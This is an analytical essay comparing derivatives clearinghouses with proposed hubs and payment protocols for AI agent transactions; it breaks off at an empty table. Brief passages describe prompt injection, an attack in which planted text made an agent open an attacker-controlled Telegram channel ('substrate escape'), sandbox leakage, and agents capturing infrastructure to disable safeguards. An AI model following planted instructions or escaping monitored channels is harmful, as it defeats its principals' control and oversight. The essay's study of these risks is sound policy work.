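# Central clearing as a model for routing transactions between AI agents

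## What a clearinghouse does and what is proposed for AI agents

A clearinghouse stands between the members of a market, so that each member deals with one central body instead of with every other member. London's banks began to clear cheques this way in the eighteenth century, and futures exchanges have long had clearinghouses. After the financial crisis of 2007–09, governments made clearing compulsory for much of the trade in derivatives, contracts whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate or a bond price.

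Since 2025 several researchers have proposed institutions similar to clearinghouses for AI agents. An AI agent is software built on an AI model that plans and takes actions, such as buying goods or delegating work, for a person or organisation, called its principal. The proposals would send transactions between agents of different principals through a hub, meaning any intermediary through which many agents' transactions pass. How much of the financial model carries over depends on what a clearinghouse does with a trade.

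### One swap, from agreement to settlement

Bank A has borrowed $10 million at a floating interest rate and fears that the rate will rise. It can protect itself with an interest-rate swap. *International finance through the lens of BIS statistics* (2025), an article from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), a bank for central banks, explains such swaps using a loan of the same size. Under the swap, A agrees to pay bank B a fixed 4% a year on $10 million for five years, and B agrees to pay A the floating rate on the same sum. The banks never exchange the $10 million, known as the notional amount, and use it only to calculate the interest. When they sign, the swap is worth nothing to either side.

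Suppose rates then rise and the market expects a floating rate of 5% for the full five years. A now expects to receive $100,000 a year more than it pays, which is worth about $430,000 today. That amount is A's exposure, which is what it would lose if its counterparty failed now. While the contract is bilateral, between A and B alone, A has to rely on B's solvency and on whatever collateral they agreed.

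In finance, clearing covers the steps between a trade and its settlement, including deciding who carries this risk. If A and B send the swap to a central counterparty (CCP), novation replaces their contract with two, one between A and the CCP and one between the CCP and B. The CCP stands between buyer and seller in this way on every trade it clears, and it owes A the money whether or not B pays. A and B can do this because they are clearing members, firms admitted to deal with the CCP directly. Smaller firms have to clear through a member, as its clients. According to *Central clearing* (2015), another BIS article, the large CCPs for privately traded derivatives had relatively few members, and even fewer of those members took on clients.

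Novation alone would only move the risk to the CCP, so the CCP requires each member to post margin, which is collateral against that member's own possible losses. Initial margin is a deposit against the losses that could build up while the CCP disposes of a failed member's contracts. Variation margin covers changes in the swap's value. At least once a day, the CCP revalues the swap, collects the loss from the side that lost and passes it to the side that gained. In the example, B pays the $430,000 gradually as rates rise, so A is never owed much. The CCP also nets each member's obligations, meaning that opposite obligations cancel each other. All members pay into a default fund, which covers losses beyond the defaulter's own resources.

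Settlement is the payment itself. On each interest date, one party pays the other the difference between the fixed and floating amounts, and the swap ends after the last date. Under the payment system's rules, no one can undo a transfer after a set moment called settlement finality. Clearing matters because the swap stays open for five years before the last payment settles.

### What 2008 exposed and what governments did

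Before the reforms, clearing covered less than half of the derivatives market. When the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed in September 2008, firms that had traded with it bilaterally had to work out what it owed them, replace their hedges and wait with its other creditors in the bankruptcy. The CCPs kept operating during extreme price swings, and they soon either moved the positions of Lehman's clients to other members or liquidated them.

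The insurer AIG, which the US government rescued that same week, had a different weakness. It had sold a huge volume of credit default swaps, contracts that pay out if a borrower defaults, and held few offsetting positions. For much of this business, it owed collateral only once the insured securities lost value or its own credit rating fell, and then the demands came all at once. Supervisors had anticipated little of this, since the potential payout on such a contract does not appear on a balance sheet. A CCP would have required margin from the first day. But AIG had tailored many of its contracts to particular bundles of mortgage debt, so a clearing duty limited to standard contracts might well not have covered them.

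In 2009, at Pittsburgh, the leaders of the G20 group of large economies agreed that all standardised derivatives should go through CCPs. The United States put this into the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 and the European Union into the European Market Infrastructure Regulation (EMIR) of 2012. Under each law, once regulators decide that a type of contract is suitable, the firms it covers must send every new contract of that type to an approved CCP. This is mandatory routing, a legal duty to send a class of transactions through an approved hub.

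In the most recent BIS statistics, for the end of 2025, CCPs had cleared 78.8% of the notional amount of interest-rate derivatives and 70.2% of credit default swaps. *Key Trends in the Size and Composition of OTC Derivatives Markets* (2026), from the industry's trade association, ISDA, compiles these figures. The shares are somewhat too high because a trade between two dealers becomes two contracts when a CCP clears it, so the statistics count it twice. Halving the cleared amount turns a reported share *s* into (*s*/2) / (1 − *s*/2), which is 64.9% for interest-rate derivatives and 54.0% for credit default swaps. ISDA treats these as minimum rates, since many trades are made with a CCP from the start and need no such correction.

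BIS's *Central clearing predominates in OTC interest rate derivatives markets* (2016) reported uncorrected shares of 75% and 37% in mid-2016, with less than 2% for currency and equity derivatives. Currency derivatives remain mostly outside central clearing, partly because the parties exchange the full principal and already have ways to make both payments happen together. Aramonte and Huang's *OTC derivatives* (2019) found that contracts under a clearing duty were close to fully cleared, while clearing rates stayed low for some products that were short-lived or had liquid bilateral markets. AI agents' purchases would mostly be short-lived too, so the model may not extend well to them.

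It is harder to establish whether clearing made banks safer in the crisis. *Central clearing* uses a regression on 583 banks in Europe and the United States to relate the rise in each bank's expected default probability between 2007 and 2009 to the volume of transactions that CCPs handled in its banking system. Banks in systems with more clearing were less likely to be among the quarter whose default probability rose most. The article calls this result preliminary, and the protective effect was weaker where the CCPs cleared derivatives, the market the reform targeted. National differences that the regression does not capture could also explain the result.

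### What agents would be transacting

A transaction between agents commits their principals to do something, such as make a payment, deliver goods, carry out work or give access to data. *Trust at Machine Speed* (Chiu, 2025) describes a purchase in which a laboratory's agent orders 500 units of a compound at $12 each. The supplier's agent confirms the order but has matched it to a catalogue entry of slightly different purity. The agents then arrange delivery and payment, and both log agreement at every step. The mistake comes to light when the wrong compound arrives, or later, when an experiment produces unreliable results. Chiu calls this semantic drift.

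*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) illustrates a delegated task with the example of producing a financial report. A coordinating agent asks a search agent for news and company filings, has a document-reading agent extract the revenue and income figures from them, passes the figures to an agent that can run code for the trend analysis, and writes up the result. If each agent belongs to a different company, every hand-over is a transaction, though some may involve no money.

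Neither case looks much like a swap. The swap's value follows a published interest rate, so anyone can calculate what either bank stands to lose. The laboratory could lose $6,000 plus the cost of a ruined experiment, which has no market price. A CCP protects A against a counterparty that cannot pay, whereas the laboratory's supplier is solvent and willing but has misunderstood the order.

AI agents from different companies still rarely deal with each other. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) consulted companies in mid-2026 for *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a Gradient Institute study for Australia's industry department, and found mostly in-house assistants and tightly restricted customer-service agents. When an agent does negotiate with another company, it often deals with a human, as with the software that negotiates with suppliers for Walmart. Payment companies have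 begun to build protocols for agents' purchases, but the market that the proposed clearinghouses would serve mostly does not exist yet.

### The proposals

Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar (2025) propose clearinghouses in *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents* out of concern about large technology platforms. They want people to have agents that serve only their user and that no platform company controls. A market of such agents would have no platform owner to police it, and its billions of tiny transactions would be too many to regulate directly. Clearinghouses would police it instead. They would keep agents from manipulating one another or planting hidden instructions in each other's input (prompt injection), watch for collusion, fraud and harm to outsiders, and offer recourse after misconduct. Kapoor and colleagues think clearinghouses would most likely be independent secure servers, modeled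 on today's online payment infrastructure, and an agent might need a credential to transact.

In a footnote, they ask whether clearinghouses would become the new platforms. They think not, because platforms bundle many functions and a clearinghouse would have one discrete role. This answer is weak because admission, security, monitoring and recourse are already four functions, and a firm that performed all of them for a whole market would have much of what makes a platform powerful.

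Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind worry instead that many limited agents trading skills with one another could together amount to a general intelligence, perhaps without anyone noticing at first. They propose that agents trade inside a sandbox where every channel to the outside world is defined, monitored and gated. An agent that runs code would have to send any request to an agent that holds data through a deliberately slow, monitored gateway. A tamper-proof ledger would record decisions, and circuit breakers would slow or halt activity when it surged. An agent would deposit a stake before taking on high-consequence work and lose the stake if an independent AI overseer found malice or negligence.

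The stake is similar to margin, but it depends on someone correctly determining who is at fault, whereas margin covers a loss regardless of blame. Gating is difficult for a different reason. The market is useful only insofar as it affects the real world, and every channel through which it does so is also a possible way out of the market. Tomašev and colleagues call this the leakage problem, and they acknowledge that many of their measures have yet to be developed in practice.

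Chiu bases the model on cheque clearing. In the 1770s every London bank sent clerks to every other bank each day, until the clerks began meeting at the Five Bells, a tavern on Lombard Street, to exchange cheques. In Chiu's account, the formal clearinghouse that followed determined who could take part, how they communicated and whether the agreed payments were carried out. A clearinghouse for AI agents would first verify that a principal has the means and authority its agent claims, then check for drift while the agents negotiate, and finally confirm that the transaction was carried out.

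In the three proposals, "clearing" mostly means deciding whether an obligation was met, whereas in derivatives it means taking over the risk that someone will fail to meet it. None of the proposals would make a hub the counterparty to agents' contracts in the way a CCP is. Chiu's proposal also centers on measuring how far two agents' understandings have moved apart, and according to the essay, researchers have no metric for this.

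### Where a common hub could stand

Whether anyone could require agents to use a hub depends on who governs the agents. Reid and colleagues sort deployments into three tiers by the minimum set of common rules that binds any two interacting agents.

Under singular governance, one organisation runs every agent. It can already log, restrict and stop all of them, so an outside hub would add little. Under federated governance, several organisations put their agents into a shared environment and accept common rules, which they negotiate among themselves or take from a mediating party such as an online marketplace. A hub fits easily here because the participants have signed an agreement and share infrastructure that can enforce message formats, check identities and monitor all the agents. In open environments, no central authority governs the agents, they distrust strangers by default, and common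 standards are voluntary. Someone could build a hub there, but using it would also be voluntary.

A law on mandatory routing would in effect move a class of transactions from the open tier to the federated one, and would then have to keep them there. Unlike a bank clearing swaps, an agent can be diverted by a line of text on a web page. Reid and colleagues describe "substrate escape", in which an outside party induces a running agent to continue over a channel that its owner does not control. The security firm Zenity Labs demonstrated this with planted instructions that made an agent set up a new chat connection and take messages from an attacker over Telegram.

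### Recording, checking, guaranteeing, reversing

A mandate for agents could require a hub only to record what agents agreed and did, without the other functions of a CCP. US rules already require firms to report swaps to data repositories, which do not guarantee the trades. ISDA draws on one of these repositories for its trading figures. A record of the laboratory's order would have shown agreement throughout, so it would have helped only afterwards, in working out who had misread what.

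Checking happens before a transaction goes through. A hub that compared the catalogue numbers on both sides would have caught the error while it cost nothing to correct. The gateway that Tomašev and colleagues propose would check requests, but its operator would not have to cover the loss if a bad one got through.

Guaranteeing transactions is the expensive role, because the hub must cover the loss when one side fails to perform. This is why a CCP needs margin and a default fund. Non-performance on a swap is a missed payment, but for the laboratory's order the hub would first have to decide whether a slightly different purity counts as performance. Guaranteeing agents' purchases would therefore require a good deal of judgment.

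A hub could also be able to reverse a transaction, for instance by cancelling the order and returning the $6,000. A guarantee does not require this, since a CCP can pay A what it is owed without cancelling the contract. Reid and colleagues include cancellation windows among the controls a shared framework might provide, but point out that they work only at human speed. An agent may have passed on the goods or data before the transaction is cancelled.

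All these roles depend on many agents passing through one place. Tomašev and colleagues consider that an advantage because overseers could regulate visible transactions instead of aligning the hidden workings of a single powerful system. They also warn that powerful people or the agents themselves could capture the central infrastructure and disable its safeguards or turn them into weapons.

Finance became concentrated even without AI. At the end of 2014, two CCPs handled nearly 60% of the cleared volume in the BIS's statistics, since netting and high fixed costs give larger CCPs an advantage. The large banks were the CCPs' members, their sources of emergency cash and the managers of their collateral. *Clearing risks in OTC derivatives markets* (2018) warned that under stress these ties could cause banks and CCPs to destabilise each other. A well-funded CCP absorbs small shocks, but a shock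 that exhausts its resources can reach all its members. It is unclear whether hubs would make agents easier to govern or create new single points of failure for everything agents do through them.

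## Payment networks and platforms that already stand between agents

Hubs for agents' purchases are forming even though no law requires agents to route purchases through them. Agents need a way to pay, and payment companies already stand between buyers and sellers. Since 2025, Google, the card networks Visa and Mastercard, the crypto exchange Coinbase, and OpenAI with the payment processor Stripe have published protocols or rules for such purchases. According to PYMNTS, a payments-news outlet, the card networks are competing to own the rules for giving an AI permission to pay, as well as the transaction volume. For now, usually only the buyer is an agent, and the seller is a shop's website or an online service.

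A law firm's alert on Mondaq describes a purchase that is a good test of these systems. A traveller gives an agent criteria for a flight, and the agent books a ticket that meets them all. But the connection leaves the traveller only an hour to clear customs and recheck bags. Suppose the ticket costs $400. Whichever system handles the payment, someone has to identify the agent, check that it was allowed to buy, and move the money, and someone bears the loss if the traveller rejects the ticket.

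### Cards

Many shops block automated visitors, so the agent first has to show the airline that it is a legitimate buyer. Under the Trusted Agent Protocol, which Visa developed with the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, the agent attaches a cryptographic signature to its request. Only the holder of a secret key can produce the signature, but anyone with the matching public key can check it. The signed message identifies the sender as a trusted agent interested in a specific product and shows whether the customer already has an account with the merchant. It can also carry payment data.

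Visa (2026) announced a directory of agents and merchants that it has verified, and it has written rules for the companies behind the agents. Witherspoon, Carroll and Perfetti (2026) date the rules to 18 April 2026 in their Mondaq alert, *Visa's Agentic Payment Rules Expose Compliance Tensions*. They report that a company that lets users buy through AI agents must register with the network, authenticate each user's instruction, enforce limits that match what the user delegated, and keep records. Visa therefore decides which agents count as trusted, while the agent's provider checks that each purchase is within the authority the user gave. Kapoor and colleagues suggested that agents might need a credential to transact, and Visa already runs something close to that for its own network.

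Mastercard's consumer system, Agent Pay, is similar. According to Mastercard's *Agentic Commerce*, the cardholder sets permissions and limits, and the agent pays with a token that stands in for the card number. The merchant and the cardholder's bank can both see that an agent made the purchase. *Mastercard agentic commerce is here* (Digital Commerce 360, 2025) reported that Mastercard's chief executive told analysts in October 2025 that the network had carried its first agent transaction that quarter.

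On both networks the money moves as it does in any card purchase, from the traveller's bank to the airline's bank. In the United States, who bears the loss depends on the kind of account behind the card. Debit cards fall under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act. A consumer who gives an agent their credentials is presumed to have authorised its payments, even those outside the instructions, so the traveller loses the $400. With a credit card, the payment probably also counts as authorised, but the traveller can dispute a service that was not what the parties agreed. If the dispute succeeds, the airline usually loses the money. Businesses paying by wire transfer have the least protection, because an order that passed the bank's agreed security procedure generally binds the customer even when nobody authorised it.

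The traveller might instead try to recover the $400 from the company that provided the agent. According to the alert on Mondaq, no statute settles that claim, and courts would have to consider what the user said, what the agent understood and what records exist. Large merchants can shift some of the risk to the agent's provider by contract, but most small ones lack the bargaining power. Visa's registration rules help here mainly by producing such records.

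American Express has gone further and promised to cover erroneous purchases by agents registered on its network, as The Paypers' *Chargebacks911 flags dispute risk gap in agentic commerce* reports. The value of this promise depends on what counts as an error. The flight met every instruction the traveller gave, so a company that covers only errors could reasonably refuse to pay for it. In the same article, Chargebacks911 warns that the networks have launched agent payments without working out how to assign liability. Chargebacks911 sells dispute software and profits from that worry, but the unsettled state of US law supports the warning.

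### Checkout inside an assistant

OpenAI and Stripe's Agentic Commerce Protocol (ACP) lets a user buy without leaving a conversation with an AI assistant. *How Agentic AI Will Reshape Payments* (Davidovic and Tourpe, 2026), a staff note from the International Monetary Fund (IMF), describes its use in ChatGPT's Instant Checkout. OpenAI doesn't need to identify another party's agent, because the agent is its own product. The user approves a payment method in advance, and the agent can charge it without handling the card details. The purchase runs through ordinary card processing, so the card rules again determine who bears the loss.

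Davidovic and Tourpe report that the service began charging a 4% fee on agent-led sales in early 2026, which would be $16 on the traveller's ticket. They cite a Stripe document from 2025, so the figure may be a planned fee rather than what merchants actually paid.

Other platforms now occupy the same position. Google's Universal Commerce Protocol, launched in January 2026, lets people buy from retailers such as Etsy and Wayfair inside Google's search and its Gemini assistant. Amazon's "Buy for Me" uses its shopping assistant to complete purchases on other companies' websites. In each case, one company supplies the agent, shows the user the offers and provides the checkout. The hubs forming around assistants therefore combine several roles and belong to platforms, unlike the clearinghouses Kapoor and colleagues want.

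### Signed mandates

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) has the narrower purpose of proving that the agent had authority. The traveller signs a mandate that states what the agent may buy, the spending limit, the conditions and who is acting. Before any money moves, software checks the agent's request against the mandate. A $700 ticket would fail under a $500 mandate, and the agent would have to try again. AP2 leaves the payment itself to other systems, such as cards, or stablecoins through an extension. The payment method's rules therefore determine who bears the loss, though both sides would have better evidence in a dispute.

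The one-hour connection would pass this check, because the mandate did not mention connection times. The traveller could add a two-hour minimum, but the mandate would still omit something else, perhaps a change of airport. As the lawyers on Mondaq point out, nobody can specify every contingency, and asking the user to approve the terms of each purchase would make the agent much less useful.

Davidovic and Tourpe identify a legal version of this problem, which they call the instruction gap. Under most payment law, every payment order should trace back to an instruction from the account holder or a legally recognised agent. With a mandate, the account holder approves a whole class of future payments and may never have seen the one in dispute. Davidovic and Tourpe expect the gap to cost account holders money through unexpected payments and payment companies money through disputes.

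They propose dividing a payment into three layers. In the first, the AI agent interprets what the user wants and proposes a purchase. A language model can respond differently to the same request, so its proposals are not final. In the second, fixed rules check the proposal against the mandate and legal requirements such as sanctions lists. The third carries out approved proposals unchanged. AP2 belongs mainly in the second layer, and card networks and blockchains in the third. This is a sensible way to stop an agent from exceeding explicit limits, but it does little for the traveller, whose agent made its mistake in the first layer and stayed within the rules of the second.

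### Payments of a few cents

x402, a payment protocol that Coinbase built, is mostly for digital services that cost cents, such as a single request for data. An agent asks a server for the data, and the server replies with a price and the web's standard code 402, "Payment Required". The agent signs a payment from its wallet, and the server checks the payment and then sends the data. The payment is normally in a stablecoin, a crypto token that its issuer tries to keep at a fixed value, usually one dollar.

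An agent needs only a funded wallet to pay, so nobody has to identify it. The wallet's software can enforce limits the principal has set, and the money moves over a blockchain. No card network is involved that could reverse the payment, so the buyer usually bears the loss if the data turn out to be worthless.

Gong (2026), in *Agent-to-Agent Finance*, expects agents to begin in crypto markets because public blockchains already let software-controlled addresses transact. In regulated finance, a new counterparty has to open an account, pass identity and money-laundering checks, and agree on liability. Agents therefore already have the technical means to experiment in crypto markets, though Gong does not conclude that these markets are safer.

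Mastercard is trying to use its own network to support such payments. Mastercard (2026) announced Agent Pay for Machines in June, and developers got early access in October, though the service was still a pilot and not on sale, according to The Block's *Mastercard opens early access to AI agent payments* (2026). In a demonstration, a marketing agency called Hype gave an agent a budget and asked it to prepare a campaign for a protein bar. The agent made nine payments over x402 to buy social media research from one provider and eight images from another. BVNK, a Mastercard subsidiary, acted as the agent's wallet. Coinbase supplied the infrastructure for funding the wallet, and Coinbase's blockchain, Base, settled the payments.

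For each payment, the agent created a signed voucher, valid only within the approved limits. etailment's *Mastercard* (2026) explains that the seller can check a voucher, deliver immediately, and redeem several vouchers together later. Neither seller needed the agency to open a customer account. Mastercard issues the agent a credential that identifies it, the agency sets the limits, and software enforces them. Mastercard's product page, *Agent Pay for Machines*, also promises a settlement guarantee, so a seller with a valid voucher should get paid. The page does not extend that guarantee to the buyer, who could still receive eight unusable images.

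### How much passes through, and whose coin it uses

The best-known count of agents' payments comes from the crypto investment firm Keyrock. Harvey, in *Who Pays the Agent?*, reports 176 million x402 payments worth more than $73 million. The count covers the year to April 2026, according to Bitcoinist's *Crypto Payments Go Autonomous As AI Agents Execute 176M Transactions*. The median payment was between 1 and 10 cents, and 76% of payments were below 30 cents, roughly the fixed fee on a card payment.

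The average payment was about 41 cents, several times the median. If the 76% refers to the number of payments, then half of all payments were for at most 10 cents and another 26% were for at most 30 cents. Those payments could have totaled no more than about $22.5 million, so the remaining quarter must have accounted for at least two-thirds of the money.

The count is also a poor measure of how many AI agents are buying things for anyone, because a simple script with a wallet makes the same kind of payment as an agent that plans its own purchases. Harvey acknowledges that the machine economy "just isn't doing commerce yet" and describes a shift from bot activity toward agent commerce that is still under way.

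Harvey wrote the report with Coinbase, the payments blockchain Tempo and a third crypto firm, Virtuals. Coinbase built x402, and Tempo launched a competing protocol with Stripe. They stand to gain if businesses accept the report's argument that agents need blockchains because card fees make small payments uneconomical. The argument holds for a three-cent purchase charged to a card on its own. It is weaker if sellers can pool vouchers, since one 30-cent fee on a thousand three-cent purchases is 1% of the total. But Mastercard's demonstration settled on a blockchain, so it did not show that cards can do this cheaply.

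Of the 176 million payments, 98.6% were in USDC, a stablecoin issued by the company Circle. Harvey warns that agent payments therefore depend on one company's reserves, legal standing and technology, and complains that nobody in the industry discusses this publicly. The percentage covers only one protocol and is based on the number of payments, not their value, so USDC's share of the money could be lower. Cards and other stablecoins exist, so Bitcoinist overstates the risk when it writes that a failure at Circle would leave the agent economy with no alternative. But an agent that holds only USDC, and buys from sellers that accept only USDC, would be unable to buy anything until someone changed both. Davidovic and Tourpe note that stablecoins have lost their fixed value under stress before.

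For cards, the available figures mostly count companies. The Paypers' *Visa extends Agentic Ready to acceptance* reports that more than 175 card issuers in 45 markets are testing agent payments in Visa's programme, and that over 140 merchants, processors and other firms have joined on the selling side. The payment processor Worldline says it completed live agent purchases in several European countries in the summer of 2026. None of this can be compared with the x402 figures, and a bank that tests agent payments may handle very few.

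Concentration is also growing across the different routes. Harvey divides agent payments into six layers, including wallets, protocols and settlement, and finds Coinbase and Stripe active in five each. Rival systems connect to one another too. A Visa product lets merchants accept purchases started through ACP, Google's commerce protocol, the protocol from Stripe and Tempo, or Visa's own. The Chinese network UnionPay has released another protocol meant to work with others, according to American Banker's *Visa expands agentic commerce; Revolut battles Italian regulators*. A merchant can then reach many kinds of agent through one connection, but would lose access to all of them if that connection failed.

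Agents can disrupt a payment system even when every company in it is sound. Davidovic and Tourpe worry that agents built on similar models will react to the same signal in the same way. If thousands of companies' agents decide to pay suppliers at the same moment, banks could run short of cash for the day even though every payment is within its mandate. This would harm payment systems, companies whose payments arrive late and customers whose payments fail. The argument rests largely on an analogy with automated trading, and $73 million a year is far too little to strain a large payment system.

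The note is less useful as guidance for regulators. It lists eleven risks, each with an underlying market failure, but does not rank them by size or likelihood. It also represents the views of two staff members and not necessarily those of the IMF.

### Compared with a central counterparty

The table compares a CCP with the two kinds of system that move money. It leaves out AP2 and ACP because they send payments through other systems.

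| Function | CCP | Card networks | x402 without Mastercard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admission | Admits clearing members | Register or credential agents and their providers | Anyone with a funded wallet |
| Check before execution | Is the contract eligible for clearing? | Is the agent known, and is the payment within its limits? | Is the signed payment valid? |
| Netting | Across each member's contracts | Between banks | None |
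| If the payer fails | CCP still pays, using margin and then the default fund | Network covers banks' obligations to each other | Seller does not deliver |
| If the purchase is unsuitable | Does not arise for a standard swap | Depends on the account and the law | Buyer usually bears the loss |

A card network acts more like a CCP for its member banks than for agents. It adds up what each bank owes and is owed, and the bank pays or receives the difference. The network also compensates members if another member fails to pay, and it can demand collateral from weaker ones. But it doesn't net payments between agents, so if two companies' agents buy from each other all day, every purchase goes through as a separate payment.

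Mastercard's pooled vouchers save on fees by combining small payments, but unlike netting, they don't reduce what either side owes. Suppose agent A buys $3 of data from B in a hundred small purchases, and B buys $2 of images from A. Pooling reduces these to two transfers, $3 from A to B and $2 from B to A. Netting would leave a single transfer of $1 from A to B.

Paying by voucher also creates a risk that immediate payment avoids, because the seller is giving credit from delivery until settlement. Clearing covers this kind of gap in derivatives, but here the gap probably lasts hours or days, compared with five years for the swap, and the spending limit caps the amount. If the business has paid the full limit in advance, there may be almost nothing to insure. If it is spending on credit, somebody has to track the total across sellers, because one seller cannot tell from its own vouchers how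 much the agent has promised to others. Mastercard's guarantee is the closest any of these routes comes to a CCP's promise to pay, but Mastercard does not explain on its product page who funds the guarantee or what would void it.

None of these routes guarantees that the buyer gets what it ordered. Gong lists the information a market needs about an agent's transaction: who authorised it, what limits the mandate set, which counterparty the agent chose, whether the service was delivered and how to reconstruct events afterwards. The payment systems mostly cover authorisation and records. In Chiu's laboratory example, a registered agent with a valid mandate could have stayed within its limit, passed every check and still paid for the wrong compound. To guarantee delivery, a hub would have to compare the goods with the order, which would require both agents to describe the compound in the same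 terms.

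## Making agent transactions uniform enough to route

Derivatives dealers also had to agree on common terms before they could send most of their trades to CCPs, because a CCP can safely take over only contracts that it can value, margin and close out.

The interest-rate swap between banks A and B meets all these conditions. Published rates determine its value, and the CCP can use their history to estimate how much margin would cover several days of large losses. If B fails, the CCP can close out B's position by finding another bank to take it on, because many banks trade the same swap.

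Suppose instead that the swap ends early if A sells a particular subsidiary. To value the swap and set its margin, the CCP would have to guess how likely the sale is, and A knows far more about that than anyone else. Few banks would want B's side of the contract, and any that took it could demand a steep discount when the CCP most needed a buyer.

### How dealers rewrote credit default swaps

The buyer of a credit default swap pays the seller a regular premium for protection against a default. Before 2009, the two sides usually set the premium at whatever level made the contract worth nothing at the start. Contracts on the same borrower signed a week apart could therefore have different premiums and not fully cancel out. In April 2009, the industry changed the contract and its trading conventions together, in what traders called the Big Bang. The Society of Actuaries' *The CDS Big Bang* (2009)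 gives central clearing as the most prominent reason for the changes.

Markit's *The CDS Big Bang* (2009), a guide the data company published a month beforehand, explains that North American swaps would carry a fixed premium of either 1% or 5% a year, with a lump sum at the start to make up the difference from the market price. If protection on $10 million of debt costs 2.5% a year, a buyer on the 1% contract pays $100,000 a year instead of $250,000, a difference of $750,000 over five years. The lump sum is smaller than that because the seller receives it early and because the yearly payments would have stopped at a default.

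Start dates caused a less obvious mismatch. ISDA's *Big Bang Protocol* (2009) gives the example of a firm that sells protection on 1 January and buys the same protection on 1 February. If the borrower defaulted on 15 January, the firm had to pay on the first contract but could not collect on the second, which had not yet begun. Under the new terms, both contracts cover any default in the 60 days before someone reports it, whatever their start dates. A CCP replacing a failed member's contracts would have had the same gap, because the replacements always start later than the originals.

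The parties to each contract also used to decide between themselves whether a default had occurred. ISDA set up a committee for each of five regions, with votes for ten dealers and five other firms. Each committee's decisions bind every contract that uses the new terms. Members may hold swaps that a decision affects, which is a good reason for the rules to provide for review. After a default, the committee normally holds an auction of the borrower's debt to set a single payout. At an auction price of 30 cents on the dollar, a seller of $10 million of protection owes $7 million. Firms previously had to sign up for each auction separately. Regulators had asked for a market-wide process, according to ISDA (2012).

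Markit expected that two firms' records of a standard North American trade could then disagree on only five points: the borrower, the amount, the end date, the currency and the upfront payment. Trading desk staff would know all five and could correct an error the same day.

DerivSource's *Determinations Committees and Auction Settlement Changes Take Effect* (2009) reported that more than 2,000 parties adopted the committees and auctions for their existing contracts. Any two of them could still agree to exclude a contract between them. ISDA's protocol also excluded credit derivatives on asset-backed securities, which were broadly what AIG had sold.

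The Big Bang came five months before the G20's promise in Pittsburgh and about four years before the first US clearing requirement for credit default swaps took effect. That requirement covered only swaps on indices of many borrowers, which already had fixed premiums. Uniform terms made swaps on single borrowers easier to clear, but regulators did not then require clearing for them.

### The tests in European law

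Under EMIR, a clearing duty usually begins when a CCP seeks to clear a class of derivatives. If a national regulator authorises it, the regulator notifies the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which then has six months to consult the public and the EU's systemic-risk board and to send draft rules to the European Commission. The draft sets out whether clearing should be compulsory, for which firms and from what date. The Commission adopts the final rules, and the European Parliament or the member states' governments can object. ESMA can also identify a class that no CCP yet clears, but it can only invite proposals for clearing it.

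ESMA has to weigh three criteria, with the overall aim of reducing systemic risk:

- **Standardisation.** Do traders use common legal documents, and can they process the contracts automatically, with events such as payments following an agreed timetable?
- **Volume and liquidity.** Is the market large and stable enough, and would enough firms still be trading if a clearing member failed?
- **Pricing information.** Can participants get fair, reliable and generally accepted prices on reasonable commercial terms, and would they still be able to once clearing was compulsory?

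The criteria match what a CCP needs to do its job, which is prices to value and margin a contract and other traders to take the contract over. EMIR sets no numerical threshold for any of the criteria, so ESMA has to use judgment.

### Escaping by changing the contract

Once a duty applies to a defined class, firms can try to trade just outside that class. The European definition of interest-rate swaps for clearing specifies features such as currency, reference rate and length, and excludes swaps that contain options. If A and B agree to give A a right to cancel, their swap falls outside the class even if A never intends to use that right.

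Regulators tried to make this expensive. The G20 leaders also agreed at Pittsburgh that contracts outside CCPs should carry higher capital requirements, and margin rules followed. Large firms generally must hold enough initial margin on uncleared derivatives to cover ten days of price movements, while European CCPs must cover at least five days for privately traded derivatives. If possible losses grow with the square root of time, as risk models often assume, covering ten days requires √(10/5), or about 1.41, times as much margin as covering five, other things being equal. But firms with small portfolios are exempt, and large groups need not exchange initial margin with each other until it exceeds €50 million. US rules also prohibit evasion, so the regulator has to work out whether an unusual clause has a business purpose.

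These deterrents would be weaker for AI agents. A bank that customises a swap pays lawyers and ends up with a contract that is harder to sell. A language model can draft a new clause for every purchase at almost no cost, and a buyer who wants the goods does not plan to sell the contract. Extra margin matters little when the buyer has already paid. The scope of a mandate for agents would therefore have to depend on something harder to change than the wording of a contract.

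### Treasuries, where the trader and venue matter

The US clearing mandate for government bonds (Treasuries) has this kind of scope. Treasuries are already uniform, so the mandate's scope depends on who trades them and how. In December 2023, the SEC, the US securities regulator, adopted rules under which clearing agencies must require their members to clear eligible trades. The mandate does not cover trades between two non-members.

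For outright purchases and sales, whether a trade must be cleared can depend on the type of venue. National Law Review's *To IDB or to ECN* contrasts brokers that run anonymous order books and stand between buyer and seller with platforms on which clients ask dealers for quotes. A clearing agency member that runs such an order book must clear its trades with both sides. If an investment fund buys the same bond from a member bank after asking for a quote, the trade usually falls outside the mandate. The SEC included the order books because some traders cleared their side and others did not, so the clearing agency could not see or manage part of the risk.

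The SEC gave firms several years to prepare, then extended both deadlines by a year. Eligible purchases and sales must clear from 31 December 2026, and repos from 30 June 2027. A repo is a short-term loan in which the borrower sells securities and agrees to buy them back. Mark Uyeda, the commissioner in charge, said in September 2026 that the SEC did not currently intend another delay, according to Mondaq's *The Desk*. In a survey published that month, just over half of respondents had funded projects for repo clearing, up from 38% a year earlier.

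On 30 October the SEC (2026) exempted certain repos between affiliates and with foreign counterparties. *The SEC Opened a Repo Clearing Exit* (Gayed, 2026) explains that a firm's exempt foreign repos must stay below a set share of the combined total of those repos and the repos it clears. The share starts at 25% and falls in steps to 10% after June 2030, though the cap does not apply to firms with less than $5 billion of exempt foreign repos. At 25%, a firm needs $3 of cleared repo for every $1 it leaves uncleared, and at 10% it needs $9. Firms can therefore leave more trades uncleared if they voluntarily clear others. Gayed's newsletter promotes shares in CME, which is opening a Treasury clearinghouse, but this arithmetic does not depend on his investment case.

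The mandate will still leave out a lot of repo. Gayed cites an official estimate that it could bring in about $1.5 trillion of the roughly $5 trillion that bypasses clearing. Most of the rest uses other collateral or is between affiliates. A mandate for agents would also have gaps. It could cover every transaction by a registered provider's agents, however the agents worded it, but it would miss agents from providers that never registered.

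### Four transactions between agents

The table applies EMIR's criteria to four things that agents might do for their principals. No regulator has made such an assessment, and the entries are judgments about typical cases.

| Transaction | Standard terms | Volume and liquidity | Available prices |
|---|---|---|---|
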